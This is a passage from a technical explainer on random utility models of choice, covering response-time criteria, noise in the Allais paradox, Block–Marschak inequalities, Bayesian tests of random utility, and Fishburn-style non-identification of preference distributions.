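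The analyst also cannot conclude that y is better. Since r could be any decreasing function, the same times are compatible with differences of +1 and −1.1, which would give a mean of +0.37. The criterion can only confirm the preference suggested by a majority of choices, never overturn it, because for late enough deadlines it requires p to be at least one half.

### What stronger assumptions add

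If utility differences are symmetric around their mean, choice frequencies alone reveal which of two options is better. With response times, we can then also compare options that the person has never had to choose between.

Suppose a person picks x over z 80% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. The person may still prefer x to y, because the noise may be smaller when they compare y with z. If the noise is symmetric, the realised utility difference between x and z exceeds twice its mean as often as it falls below zero, which is in 20% of trials. The person picks x in all the trials where the difference exceeds twice its mean, and if larger differences produce faster choices, these trials are the fastest quarter of the x choices. The 25th percentile of response times for x therefore corresponds to twice the mean difference. For y, the matching percentile is 0.1/0.9, or about the 11th.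 If the 25th percentile for x is two seconds and the 11th percentile for y is three, x is further above z than y is, and the person should prefer x to y. Comparing average response times instead could give the wrong answer.

A further assumption, which the logit and the usual probit both make, is that the noise difference has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. Models of this kind are called Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. Choices alone then rank x and y through their comparisons with z, and response times also predict how often the person would choose x over y:

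1. Suppose x beats z 90% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time. Find the time by which the person has chosen y in half of all the y–z trials. This is the 71st percentile of the response times for y, since 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. It corresponds to a realised difference equal to u(y) − u(z).
2. Find the share of x choices in the x–z trials that are faster than this time. Suppose it is 88%.
3. Multiply the share by the probability of choosing x over z. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is 0.88 × 0.9, or 0.79.

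With these numbers, an analyst using a logit model would also predict 0.79 from the choice frequencies alone, but would have to assume the exact shape of the noise. With response times, the analyst doesn't need that assumption.

### How far to trust the clock

If the noise is symmetric, the general criterion always holds for the option with the higher utility. A researcher who assumes a logit model therefore loses nothing by using the criterion, at least with unlimited data. The criterion also works for drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold for one of the options. Under symmetric noise, random variation in response times does not invalidate the criterion, provided the variation is unrelated to the utilities and the utility differences can take any value.

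In the published version of their paper (2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the tools predict choices with remarkable accuracy. *Time is knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2026) extends the theory to other hidden quantities, including happiness and willingness to pay.

The main weakness is the assumption that response times depend only on the size of the utility difference. Someone who grabs a familiar brand by reflex will seem to prefer it strongly. The recorded time may include time spent reading the options. In population data, the people who prefer y may also be faster at everything. Data on a single pair of options can't reveal these problems, because every combination of choice probabilities and response times for two options fits some model of this type. The criterion also requires full distributions of response times, and if someone chooses y in three of ten trials, one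 of those distributions has to be estimated from only three response times.

Response times can help to interpret cycles, in which a person usually chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. If the person has a consistent ranking but chooses with noise, at most two of these majorities can satisfy the criterion for a strict preference, and the remaining one is the likely mistake. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times and choice frequencies to test the assumption of a consistent ranking on two data sets. It concludes that a substantial proportion of the cycles are genuine, meaning that no model combining a consistent ranking with noise can account for them.

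### A Bayesian model with response times

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, take a less cautious approach. They assume logit choice probabilities and use response times to sharpen the posterior. In one version of their model, response times follow an exponential distribution whose mean is

e^−(c₁|d| + c₂)

where d is the difference between the two fixed utilities and the analyst estimates c₁ and c₂ along with the utilities. A positive c₁ means that people answer faster when the options are further apart.

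A single response time can change which utility difference the evidence favours. Suppose that the mean response time is 10e^(−2|d|) seconds, where d is the utility difference, so that it is ten seconds when the options are equally good. The person picks x once, after eight seconds. The choice alone slightly favours a large difference, since it is 1.25 times as probable if d is 0.8 as if d is 0.2. But a response time of eight seconds is 4.8 times as probable if d is 0.2. Together, the choice and the response time favour the smaller difference by a factor of about 3.8. Response times could be very useful when someone always chooses x, because the choices alone then provide little information about how large d is.

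The calculation multiplies the two likelihoods because Jiang and colleagues assume that the choice and its response time are independent once the utilities are known. Under that assumption, choices of x and choices of y from the same menu take equally long on average. The analyst can then use response times to infer how far apart the utilities of two options are, but can't use fast choices of y to detect asymmetric noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject this type of model because in real data response times differ between choices of x and choices of y.

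Jiang and colleagues also restrict utilities to the range from 0 to 1 while keeping the standard logit noise. Either convention is harmless alone, but together they fix the scale of utility relative to the noise. People would then choose the best possible option over the worst only 73% of the time, which is implausible for many decisions.

In a test of the method, 30 people chose mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at each feature. The models that used response times and attention matched people's preferences better than models without them. But the recorded times included reading, so some of the information may have come from how hard the contracts were to understand.

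### Choices and valuations

We can also learn what people prefer by asking them to put a price on each option. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them to suit the question.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern if choices and valuations are noisy in different ways. Suppose a gamble is worth $16 to someone, and the alternative is $14 for sure. If normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations, this person would choose the sure amount 31% of the time but value the gamble below $14 only 16% of the time, and so would look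 more cautious when choosing. If the gamble were worth $12 to them, they would choose the sure amount 69% of the time and value the gamble below $14 84% of the time, and so would look more cautious when valuing.

If the noise only has to average zero, stable preferences are compatible with any pair of percentages, for the same reason that choice frequencies alone don't reveal a preference. If the noise is symmetric, one person's two percentages must be on the same side of 50%. Even without symmetry, noise with a median of zero in both cases is enough to guarantee this. Across a group of people, the same rule holds if the noise is symmetric and preferences are also distributed symmetrically and are unrelated to the noise.

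O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from earlier literature and 424 from two studies by Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, who asked the same people for both choices and valuations.

| Assumptions added to stable preferences | What the shares preferring the safer option must satisfy | Rejected in earlier literature | Rejected in McGranaghan data |
|---|---|---|---|
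| Identical noise in choices and valuations | They are equal | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to symmetrically spread preferences | They are on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise only | They differ by at most 50 percentage points | 3% | 0% |

The low rejection rates don't show that preferences are stable, because the weaker tests would miss many real differences. When O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed normal distributions throughout and linked each person's choices to their valuations, they rejected equal average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the other half, which contradicts the usual view that choosing makes people more cautious. The normality assumption may also have caused some of these rejections, since the valuations were visibly skewed.

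### Noise and the Allais paradox

The Allais paradox is the best-known evidence against expected utility. In one form of it, the common ratio effect, people choose first between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second question divides both chances of winning by four, so under expected utility it also divides the utility difference by four. Anyone who prefers the 3,000 option in the first question should therefore prefer it in the second. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that 80% chose the 3,000 option in the first question but only 35% did in the second.

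Under the logit, noise alone would produce some decline. Someone who chooses the sure 3,000 in 80% of choices has a utility difference of 1.39 between the options. Dividing the chances by four reduces this difference to 0.35, so they should choose the 25% chance of 3,000 about 59% of the time. A test that requires equal percentages would therefore wrongly reject expected utility. If the noise instead affects the utilities of the prizes, dividing the chances by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility, so the percentages should be equal.

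*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recommends a test that works in both cases. The test rejects expected utility only if a majority prefers the safer option in one question and the riskier option in the other. The paper proves that this test is unbiased under a wide range of models, including any in which the noise in the two questions has the same median.

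That condition is harder to meet in a group. Suppose 60% of people have a utility difference of 4 in favour of the sure 3,000, and the rest have a difference of 20 against it. With logit noise, 59% of the group would choose the 3,000 in the first question and 44% in the second, where the chances are divided by four, although everyone's fixed utilities satisfy expected utility. Dividing the chances makes the 60% much less consistent but barely affects the rest. Still, under the logit it can lower an individual's probability of choosing the 3,000 by at most about 27 percentage points, so no mixture of such people could produce Kahneman and Tversky's drop of 45 points.

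McGranaghan and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. They asked participants what sure amount was as good as the risky option, and what amount, won with a 25% chance, was as good as the scaled-down risky option. Under expected utility without noise, the two amounts are the same. The researchers found no systematic common ratio effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can distort average valuations as well. Without noise, someone whose utility for money is its square root would value an 80% chance of $25 at $16, since both have an expected utility of 4 (0.8 × √25 = √16). If noise adds or subtracts 0.5 from that utility with equal probability, the person states 4.5² or 3.5² dollars, which averages $16.25. In the scaled-down question, the same noise is four times as large relative to the utilities, so the answers become 6² or 2² dollars, which averages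 $20. The difference looks like a common ratio effect but comes entirely from noise. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this distortion, but can mislead if the noise in the two answers is correlated.

Using the majority test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the common ratio effect in 41% of 143 earlier studies and its reverse in 7%. They would have found the effect in 79% if they had only checked whether the percentage falls. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of cases under the majority test.

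McGranaghan and colleagues also considered a much more permissive standard, which allows any mixture of expected-utility maximisers who follow their preferences at least half the time. Most of the earlier studies are compatible with it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this standard would almost never detect a real violation. They simulated choices by people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility. The permissive standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

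Differences in the questions asked may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Echenique and Tserenjigmid computed the noiseless choices that one set of prospect theory preferences implies for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% of the combinations produced the common ratio effect, and in all of these the sure payment was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Earlier experimenters had mostly asked questions within that range, while McGranaghan and colleagues covered a wider one.

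## Testing whether any random utility model fits a person's choices

A logit may fit someone's choices badly because the noise has a different shape, or because no random utility model fits them, in which case there is no preference distribution to recover. To tell these cases apart, a test must allow noise of any shape and assume only that the distribution of utilities is the same for every menu, which every random utility model assumes.

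A model can outperform the logit and still be consistent with random utility. In 2010 Caspar Chorus introduced a model in which people try to avoid regretting the options they turn down, and it compared impressively with a logit. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues simulated the regret model and found that its choice probabilities are consistent with random utility for some parameter values, even though regret depends on what else is on the menu. The comparison is therefore evidence only against the logit, which is all Chorus claimed.

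### Regularity and the decoy effect

The simplest restriction that all random utility models share is regularity: adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing an option that was already there. If menu B contains everything in menu A and more, then

P_A(x) ≥ P_B(x) for every x in A

This is because if x has the highest utility in the larger menu on a given draw, it also has the highest utility in the smaller one.

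Regularity is much weaker than independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding a second bicycle to a choice between a bicycle and a pony may reduce the first bicycle's share from a half to a quarter while the pony keeps its half. This violates Luce's rule but not regularity, because neither original option's share has risen.

The best-known violation is the decoy effect, or asymmetric dominance effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. Suppose flat x is cheap but 40 minutes from work, and flat y is expensive but 10 minutes away. The decoy, z, costs slightly more than x and is 45 minutes away. Flat x is better than the decoy on both price and distance, while y is better only on distance. If people choose x more often when the decoy is available, they violate regularity, even if nobody chooses the decoy. No distribution of utilities can explain this, since adding z doesn't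 change how often x has higher utility than y.

A 2006 survey by Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues called the effect "highly robust", but *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, reports good evidence for such effects mainly when options have concrete attributes that are easy to compare, such as sums of money. The evidence is less clear for abstract options such as rectangles of different sizes, and some experiments have found no effect or even a reversed one. The results also depend on how the options are laid out and how long people have to choose. So violations of random utility certainly occur, but experiments designed to provoke them can't show how common they are elsewhere.

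### The complete set of restrictions

With three options, a random utility model fits the choice probabilities exactly when they satisfy regularity, but with four or more, regularity isn't enough. Block and Marschak found a larger set of inequalities that every random utility model must satisfy. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that if choice probabilities satisfy all of these inequalities, some preference distribution generates them.

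Each inequality concerns the probability of one event. Take a menu A and an option x on it, and consider the event that x beats everything else in A but loses to every option outside A. The probability of this event follows from the choice probabilities, and it cannot be negative:

the sum of (−1)^k P_B(x), over all menus B that contain A, ≥ 0

where k is the number of options in B that are not in A.

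If x, y and z are the only options and A is the menu of x and y, the sum is the probability of choosing x from A minus the probability of choosing x from all three. The first term covers the draws in which x beats y, and subtracting the second removes those in which x also beats z. The difference is therefore the probability of the ranking z, x, y, from best to worst. The same subtraction gives the probability of each of the six possible rankings.

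Davis-Stober and colleagues give these choice probabilities as an example:

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| y and z | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x and z | 0.8 | | 0.2 |
| x, y and z | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The choices between pairs look perfectly orderly, with x ahead of y and y ahead of z. Here is what the subtraction gives:

| Ranking, best to worst | Calculation | Result |
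|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x, z, y | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| y, x, z | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| y, z, x | 0.2 − 0.3 | −0.1 |
| z, x, y | 0.7 − 0.6 | 0.1 |
| z, y, x | 0.3 − 0.1 | 0.2 |

The results add up to one, but a ranking can't have a probability of −0.1, so no random utility model fits. The negative value arises because the person chooses z 20% of the time when x is the only alternative, but 30% of the time when y is also available. If the probabilities for the full menu were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, the six results would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which is a valid probability distribution over rankings.

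With a fourth option, w, random utility models imply restrictions beyond regularity. Suppose someone chooses x over y half the time, and adding either z or w alone lowers the probability of x to 0.3. Under a random utility model, x then beats y but loses to z in 20% of draws, and beats y but loses to w in 20%. Adding both z and w can therefore lower the probability of x by at most 0.4, to 0.1. If it falls to 0.05, the choices still satisfy regularity, but no random utility model fits them. The Block–Marschak sum is then 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.05 = −0.05.

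Samuel Fiorini published a short proof in 2004 that the inequalities are sufficient, and *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) builds on it. Each ranking is a route from the full set of options to the empty set that removes the best remaining option at each step. The Block–Marschak sum for x and A is the probability that flows through the step where x leaves A. The flows into and out of each set always balance, so if no flow is negative, one can split the total into complete routes. The flow along each route is the probability of that ranking. With four or more options there may be several ways to split the flow, so the choices need not determine a unique distribution over rankings.

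Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities for every option on every menu, but field data often lack some of them. For example, bus and train companies may know their own passenger numbers, while nobody knows how many people walk and how many drive. Kono and colleagues derive the extra inequalities that such incomplete data must satisfy. Researchers commonly combine the unobserved options into one "outside option", which can miss some of these inequalities.

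### A Bayes factor for an inequality

Someone whose choice probabilities satisfy every inequality can still violate some of them by chance in a short run of choices. Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions by ignoring this. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between lotteries ran in cycles, but in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Falmagne overturned his conclusions with a better statistical analysis of the same question.

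Classical significance tests are awkward here, because their usual approximations can fail when the true probabilities lie on the edge of the permitted region. Frequentist methods do exist, and Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, revisits the one that Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye applied to household demand. The Bayesian test is simpler to describe. It compares two models:

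- The unrestricted model has a prior that covers all possible choice probabilities.
- The restricted model uses the same prior, but discards every set of choice probabilities that breaks an inequality and rescales the rest.

The Bayes factor is the probability that the restricted model gave to the observed choices, divided by the probability that the unrestricted model gave to them. By Bayes' rule, it equals

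P(the inequalities hold, given the choices) / P(the inequalities hold)

with both probabilities taken from the unrestricted model. A restriction therefore earns credit for fitting the choices and for having been unlikely beforehand.

The simplest case uses only the three pairs of x, y and z. In any ranking, one or two of the statements "x beats y", "y beats z" and "z beats x" are true. Their probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, a condition called the triangle inequality. In the earlier example with three equal groups, they add up to exactly 2, so random utility permits cycles, but only within these bounds.

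Suppose the prior makes each of the three probabilities uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Together they give a point chosen uniformly from a cube. The triangle inequality excludes two opposite corners, each with a sixth of the volume, so its prior probability is 2/3. Since its posterior probability can't exceed 1, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.5, however much data there is.

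| Choices from each pair | Posterior probability of the triangle inequality | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| One, forming a cycle | 47% | 0.70 |
| Three, always the same cycle | 9% | 0.14 |
| One, following a ranking | 73% | 1.10 |
| Ten, always the same ranking | 76% | 1.13 |
| Very many, evenly split | nearly 100% | nearly 1.5 |

Evidence against the inequality has no such limit. After ten rounds of the same cycle, the Bayes factor is below 0.001. The difference arises because the unrestricted model includes all the choice probabilities that the restricted model allows. Only a third of its prior falls on probabilities that violate the inequality, so even if the inequality is true, the unrestricted model gives the observed choices at least two thirds of the probability that the restricted model gives them. If the inequality is clearly false, the restricted model excludes the true probabilities,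 and its predictions fall further behind as choices accumulate.

A perfectly consistent person provides weaker support for random utility than someone whose choices look like coin tosses. Unanimous choices put the three probabilities near 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2, the edge of the permitted region. An analyst who knew that someone always takes x over y and y over z would expect them to take x over z. The independent prior treats the three probabilities as unrelated, so it leaves a probability of nearly one in four that the true total is slightly above 2.

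### A prior that connects the menus

McCausland and Marley (2013), in *Prior distributions for random choice structures*, designed a prior that can connect choices from different menus. It gives a random "global" weight to every ranking of all the options. Each menu also has its own random "local" weights, one for each ranking of the options on it. The choice probabilities are then

P_A(x) = (g_A(x) + l_A(x)) / (g + l_A)

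Here g_A(x) is the total global weight of the rankings that put x first among the options in A, and l_A(x) is the corresponding total of A's local weights. The denominator adds up all the global weights and all of A's local weights.

Two parameters control the weights. The first, α, is their expected total for a menu. When α is small, one ranking tends to have almost all the weight, so the person nearly always makes the same choice from a given menu, whereas a large α makes the weights similar and gives every option about the same chance. For a pair of options, all choice probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely when α = 2, and smaller values make probabilities near 0 and 1 more likely.

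The second parameter, λ, is the expected share of the weight that is global. If λ is 1, only the global weights matter, and they amount to a distribution over preferences, so a random utility model is certain to hold. If λ is 0, choices from one menu give no information about choices from another. Changing λ changes how the menus are related but not the prior for any single menu.

Without this link between menus, the test would hardly work for more than a few options. In *Bayesian inference and model comparison for random choice structures*, McCausland and Marley (2014) set λ to 0 for five options and found that none of 80,000 prior draws satisfied even regularity. In their main analysis, they instead gave α and λ priors with means of 1.5 and 0.75, so that the data could inform both. Random utility then has a prior probability of about 6%.

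The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of choice probabilities from the prior and record the share that satisfies every inequality.
2. Run a Markov chain that explores the posterior. Each step proposes new weights together with new values of the parameters. The chain accepts a proposal that makes the observed choices more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old.
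3. Turn the retained weights into choice probabilities and record the share that satisfies every inequality.
4. Divide the share from step 3 by the share from step 1.

### Eighteen people choosing between pairs

McCausland and Marley first applied the method to an experiment by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, in which 18 students chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs of five lotteries. They reported natural logarithms of Bayes factors, so positive values favour a restriction and negative values count against it. The log Bayes factor for random utility was between 0.8 and 1.5 for 16 students, and −0.9 and −1.8 for the other two.

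Random utility did better than the triangle inequality for all 18. It can't be more probable than the triangle inequality, because it implies it, but it started out much less probable and the choices narrowed the gap.

This result needs careful interpretation because the data include only these students' choices between two options. With up to five options, any pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequality are compatible with some random utility model. Once the inequality holds, pairwise choices can provide further evidence only through the prior. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x with probability 2/3 each, only one set of probabilities for the three-option menu is compatible with random utility, whereas many are if all three pairs are evenly split. Under the prior, choices well inside the region allowed by the inequality are therefore better evidence for random utility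 than choices near its edge.

For the two exceptional students, the conclusion depended on the prior. Across nine versions, the log Bayes factor ranged from −1.8 to 1.3 for one and from −2.4 to 1.5 for the other.

### All 26 menus

To test random utility without relying on the prior in this way, McCausland and colleagues had 141 participants at the University of Missouri choose from every menu that could be formed from five lotteries. The lotteries came from Tversky's 1969 experiment, with prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Those with better chances of winning had smaller prizes but higher expected payoffs. Tversky had hoped that people would pick the larger prize when the chances were similar and the higher expected payoff when they were not. Choosing this way can produce cycles, so the lotteries were a fairly demanding test for random utility.

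Five options form 26 menus of two or more. Each participant chose six times from each menu, in random order, and then played one of the chosen lotteries for real money. Another 40 questions with different lotteries made it harder to remember earlier answers. Some of these included a lottery that was better than all the others in both prize and probability, or worse in both. A hundred participants got all of these questions right, and 26 more got only one wrong.

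| Log Bayes factor for random utility | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 22 |
| 0 to 1 | 93 |
| −1 to 0 | 17 |
| −3 to −1 | 5 |
| Below −4 | 4 |

The results favour random utility for 115 of the 141 people, but only weakly. On a common scale by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, a log Bayes factor between 0 and 1 is "not worth more than a bare mention", and one between 3 and 5 is strong. No participant's choices could have given strong evidence for random utility, because the 6% prior probability limits the log Bayes factor to about 2.8, and even the highest values were well below that.

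A log Bayes factor of 1.25 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.5. If the analyst initially considers the two models equally probable, the restricted model has a posterior probability of 78%. Within the unrestricted model, however, the probability that all the inequalities hold rises only from 6% to 21%. Six choices from each menu are too few to rule out small violations, so "favours random utility" means only that the restriction improved the predictions.

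The evidence against random utility was much clearer for the four people at the bottom of the table. Their posterior probabilities ranged from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 77,000, though the last figure is very imprecise because it is based on a single draw out of 80,000.

The choices supported random utility and regularity to a very similar degree. Given that regularity holds, the probability that random utility also holds was about 73% before observing the choices and stayed close to that afterwards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the restrictions that random utility adds to regularity, such as the one in the example with w.

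### Did people keep choosing in the same way?

The calculation assumes that each choice is independent of the others and that the choice probabilities don't change during the session. These assumptions might fail if people learn, get bored or remember their earlier choices. McCausland and colleagues looked for pairs of options in which someone chose one option for a while and then switched permanently to the other, and calculated how often such patterns would arise by chance.

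Twelve participants had p-values below 0.05, compared with about seven expected by chance, and five had p-values below 0.01, where one or two would be expected. One person switched exactly once in all ten pairs. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for most participants but fails for a few.

A change in preferences during the session should have little effect on the test. Suppose someone follows one random utility model in the first half and another in the second. Because the menus appear in random order, the combined choices look much like those from a mixture of the two models, and a mixture of random utility models is itself a random utility model. If the test rejects random utility, the more likely explanation is that the menu affected the person's preferences.

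Researchers disagreed more about independence in the experiment with 18 students. Michael Birnbaum reported that one test rejected independence for six of the students and another rejected it for eight. Regenwetter and colleagues replied that his p-values were invalid and that an established test did not reject independence.

### How much depends on the prior

McCausland and colleagues repeated the analysis of the 141 participants with nine priors, in which the mean of λ ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. Strong evidence against random utility stayed strong, and the log Bayes factors rarely changed sign. Those favouring random utility tended to be larger when the prior mean of λ was low, because random utility is then less probable beforehand and the data can raise its probability more.

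Priors with a high mean for λ fit most participants' choices better. This makes the test harder to interpret, because an unrestricted model with λ near 1 predicts choices that nearly satisfy random utility. A Bayes factor close to one may then mean only that six choices per menu are too few to distinguish exact random utility from something very close to it.

### Adding up the evidence from many people

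Weak evidence accumulates across people. Ten participants with a Bayes factor of 2.5 each together give a Bayes factor of about 9,500 for the claim that all ten satisfy random utility. But this claim is too strict for a group with a few clear exceptions.

McCausland and colleagues therefore supposed that each person satisfies random utility with probability p and otherwise follows the unrestricted model. If BF_i is person i's Bayes factor, the log Bayes factor for the whole group, compared with everyone following the unrestricted model, is

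the sum of ln(p × BF_i + 1 − p) over all participants

With p at 0.9, the worst violator can lower the total by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. The total is 57.4, which is overwhelming evidence. It falls to 54.7 at p = 0.75 and 53.9 at p = 0.98. The most plausible values of p lie between 0.8 and 0.96.

The pooled result also affects the probability that a given person belongs to the random utility group. If p is 0.9, that probability is 97% for someone with a Bayes factor of 3.5 and 12% for the mildest of the four clear exceptions, whose Bayes factor is about 1/66.

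This large total compares random utility with one particular alternative, and doesn't mean that 90% of people satisfy every inequality exactly. If that alternative connects the menus too loosely for nearly everyone, its shortcomings also add up across people. The support for high values of λ suggests that this accounts for some of the 57.4.

Another way to pool people is to test the choice probabilities of the population. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, surveyed 1,042 Canadians on 32 topics, including pizzas, paintings and flights. Each topic had five options and 26 menus, and about 40 people chose from each menu. Nobody saw more than one menu on the same topic, so memory and boredom could hardly make one choice depend on another. Random assignment also ensured that the people who saw different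 menus had the same mix of tastes.

If every individual satisfies random utility, the population must too, because averaging preference distributions produces another preference distribution. A violation in the population therefore means that at least one person violates random utility. But the population can satisfy random utility even when individuals violate it. For example, if a decoy pushes some people towards x and others away from it, the two effects can cancel out.

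For most of the 32 subjects, the Bayes factors slightly favoured random utility or were close to neutral. The support was much stronger when combined across subjects. The triangle inequality also had a posterior probability close to one for most subjects. This is unsurprising, because the inequality holds automatically when all pairwise choice probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and mixing people with different tastes tends to produce moderate probabilities.

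The survey results fit models with independent noise terms, such as the logit, less well. These models imply that the probability of choosing x from two menus combined is at least the product of its probabilities in the separate menus. The choices strongly contradicted this for three topics, including which city was furthest north. A mixture of people who each have independent noise can also break this rule, so the finding rules out treating the crowd as one such person but provides little evidence about any individual.

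Other population evidence goes against random utility itself. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran a large online experiment that varied the menus and the effort needed to consider the options. The standard random utility model failed to explain the choices, and the results pointed to a model in which people have different preferences and consider only some of the options. If adding an option changes which of the others people notice, it can make one of them more popular even though nobody's ranking has changed.

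## Why different populations of preferences can produce the same choices

If choice probabilities pass every test for random utility, at least one preference distribution fits them. Exactly one fits when there are two or three options, but with four or more, infinitely many often do. These distributions can differ in how many people hold a given ranking, and even in whether anyone holds it.

### Fishburn's example

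The standard example, from a 1998 handbook chapter by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, has four options and two populations. The ranking abcd puts a first, b second, c third and d last.

| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | abcd | badc |
| Population 2 | abdc | bacd |

The two populations have no ranking in common. Yet on all 11 menus of two or more options, they choose in the same proportions:

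| Menus | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The four with both a and b | a 50%, b 50% | a 50%, b 50% |
| The three with a but not b | a 100% | a 100% |
| The three with b but not a | b 100% | b 100% |
| c and d only | c 50%, d 50% | c 50%, d 50% |

Everyone ranks a and b above c and d, so people reveal their preference between c and d only when neither a nor b is available. In population 1, the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in population 2 they prefer d to c. An analyst could tell the populations apart by learning how the same person chooses between a and b and between c and d, but choice probabilities describe each choice separately. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) explains that, in general, we can recover the probability that w beats x and the probability that y beats z, but not necessarily the probability that both are true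 of the same ranking.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which population is the true one. Both predict the choices from every menu correctly, and the choices also determine how many people rank each option first, second, third and last. But the two populations can differ in how losses are spread across people. Suppose a town removes a from one menu, leaving only b, and removes c from another, leaving only d. In population 1, half of the people lose their preferred option both times and the other half lose nothing. In population 2, everyone loses their preferred option once.

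### Swapping the ends of two rankings

Population 1 becomes population 2 if we cut both of its rankings after second place and exchange the lower halves. The rankings ab|cd and ba|dc then become ab|dc and ba|cd.

The same swap works on any two rankings that have the same options in their top k places, in whatever order. If a menu contains at least one of those k options, only the upper part of each ranking, its top k places, affects the choice. If it contains none of them, only the lower part does. The swap moves equal numbers of people out of the two old rankings and into the two new ones, so each upper part and each lower part stays as common as before. The choice probabilities therefore stay the same on every menu.

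Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, prove the converse. If two preference distributions give the same choice probabilities on every menu, a finite sequence of these swaps turns one into the other. They call them Ryser swaps, after a mathematician who studied tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals.

A single swap isn't always enough. In one of their examples, three equal groups rank six options:

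| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | abcdef | baefcd | cdbafe |
| After groups 1 and 2 swap everything below second place | abefcd | bacdef | cdbafe |
| After groups 2 and 3 swap everything below fourth place | abefcd | bacdfe | cdbaef |

The first and last populations make the same choices, but no single swap turns one into the other. The swaps that connect them introduce the ranking bacdef, which nobody holds in either population, and later remove it.

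The theorem gives a way to compute an identified set. The possible swaps depend only on the number of options, so the analyst can list them before seeing any data. The analyst then finds one preference distribution that fits the choices and calculates how far swaps can raise or lower the quantity of interest before some ranking's share would become negative. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and it can be much smaller than a search over all rankings. A distribution over the 24 rankings of four options has 23 free numbers, but in Fishburn's example only one remains undetermined.

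### How many suburban commuters?

Caradonna and Turansick apply this to voters who face four transport policies: regional high-speed rail (a), buses and subways (b), a moderate congestion charge (c), and bike lanes and pedestrian zones (d). There are four groups of voters:

| Group | Ranking | Actual share | Share with fewest suburban commuters | Share with most suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
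| "Big picture" activists | abcd | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Incrementalists | badc | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Suburban commuters | abdc | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Urban commuters | bacd | 1/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Pollsters know how the electorate would choose from every menu of policies, but they don't know what share of voters belongs to each group. They want to know how many voters are suburban commuters, because a proposed policy would benefit those commuters.

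The only possible swap replaces equal numbers of suburban and urban commuters with activists and incrementalists, or the reverse. Converting commuters into activists and incrementalists shrinks the suburban group until the urban commuters run out. By then 1/8 of the electorate has moved from each commuter group, which leaves the suburban share at 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. In the other direction, the activists and incrementalists both run out after 1/4 of the electorate has moved from each group, which raises the suburban share to 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. The suburban share can therefore be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8.

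We can check these bounds without swaps. We know from the polls that 5/8 of voters prefer a to b and that 5/8 prefer d to c. Suburban commuters are the voters who have both preferences. Two groups that each contain 5/8 of the electorate must overlap by at least 1/4 of the electorate and can overlap by at most 5/8.

So the new policy might benefit anywhere from a quarter of voters to a clear majority, and polling more people in the same way would not narrow that range. Within that range, a Bayesian posterior for the share would depend on the prior, however many people responded. Nobody picks c or d when a or b is available, which rules out the other 20 rankings, so the range doesn't come from assuming that only these four groups exist.

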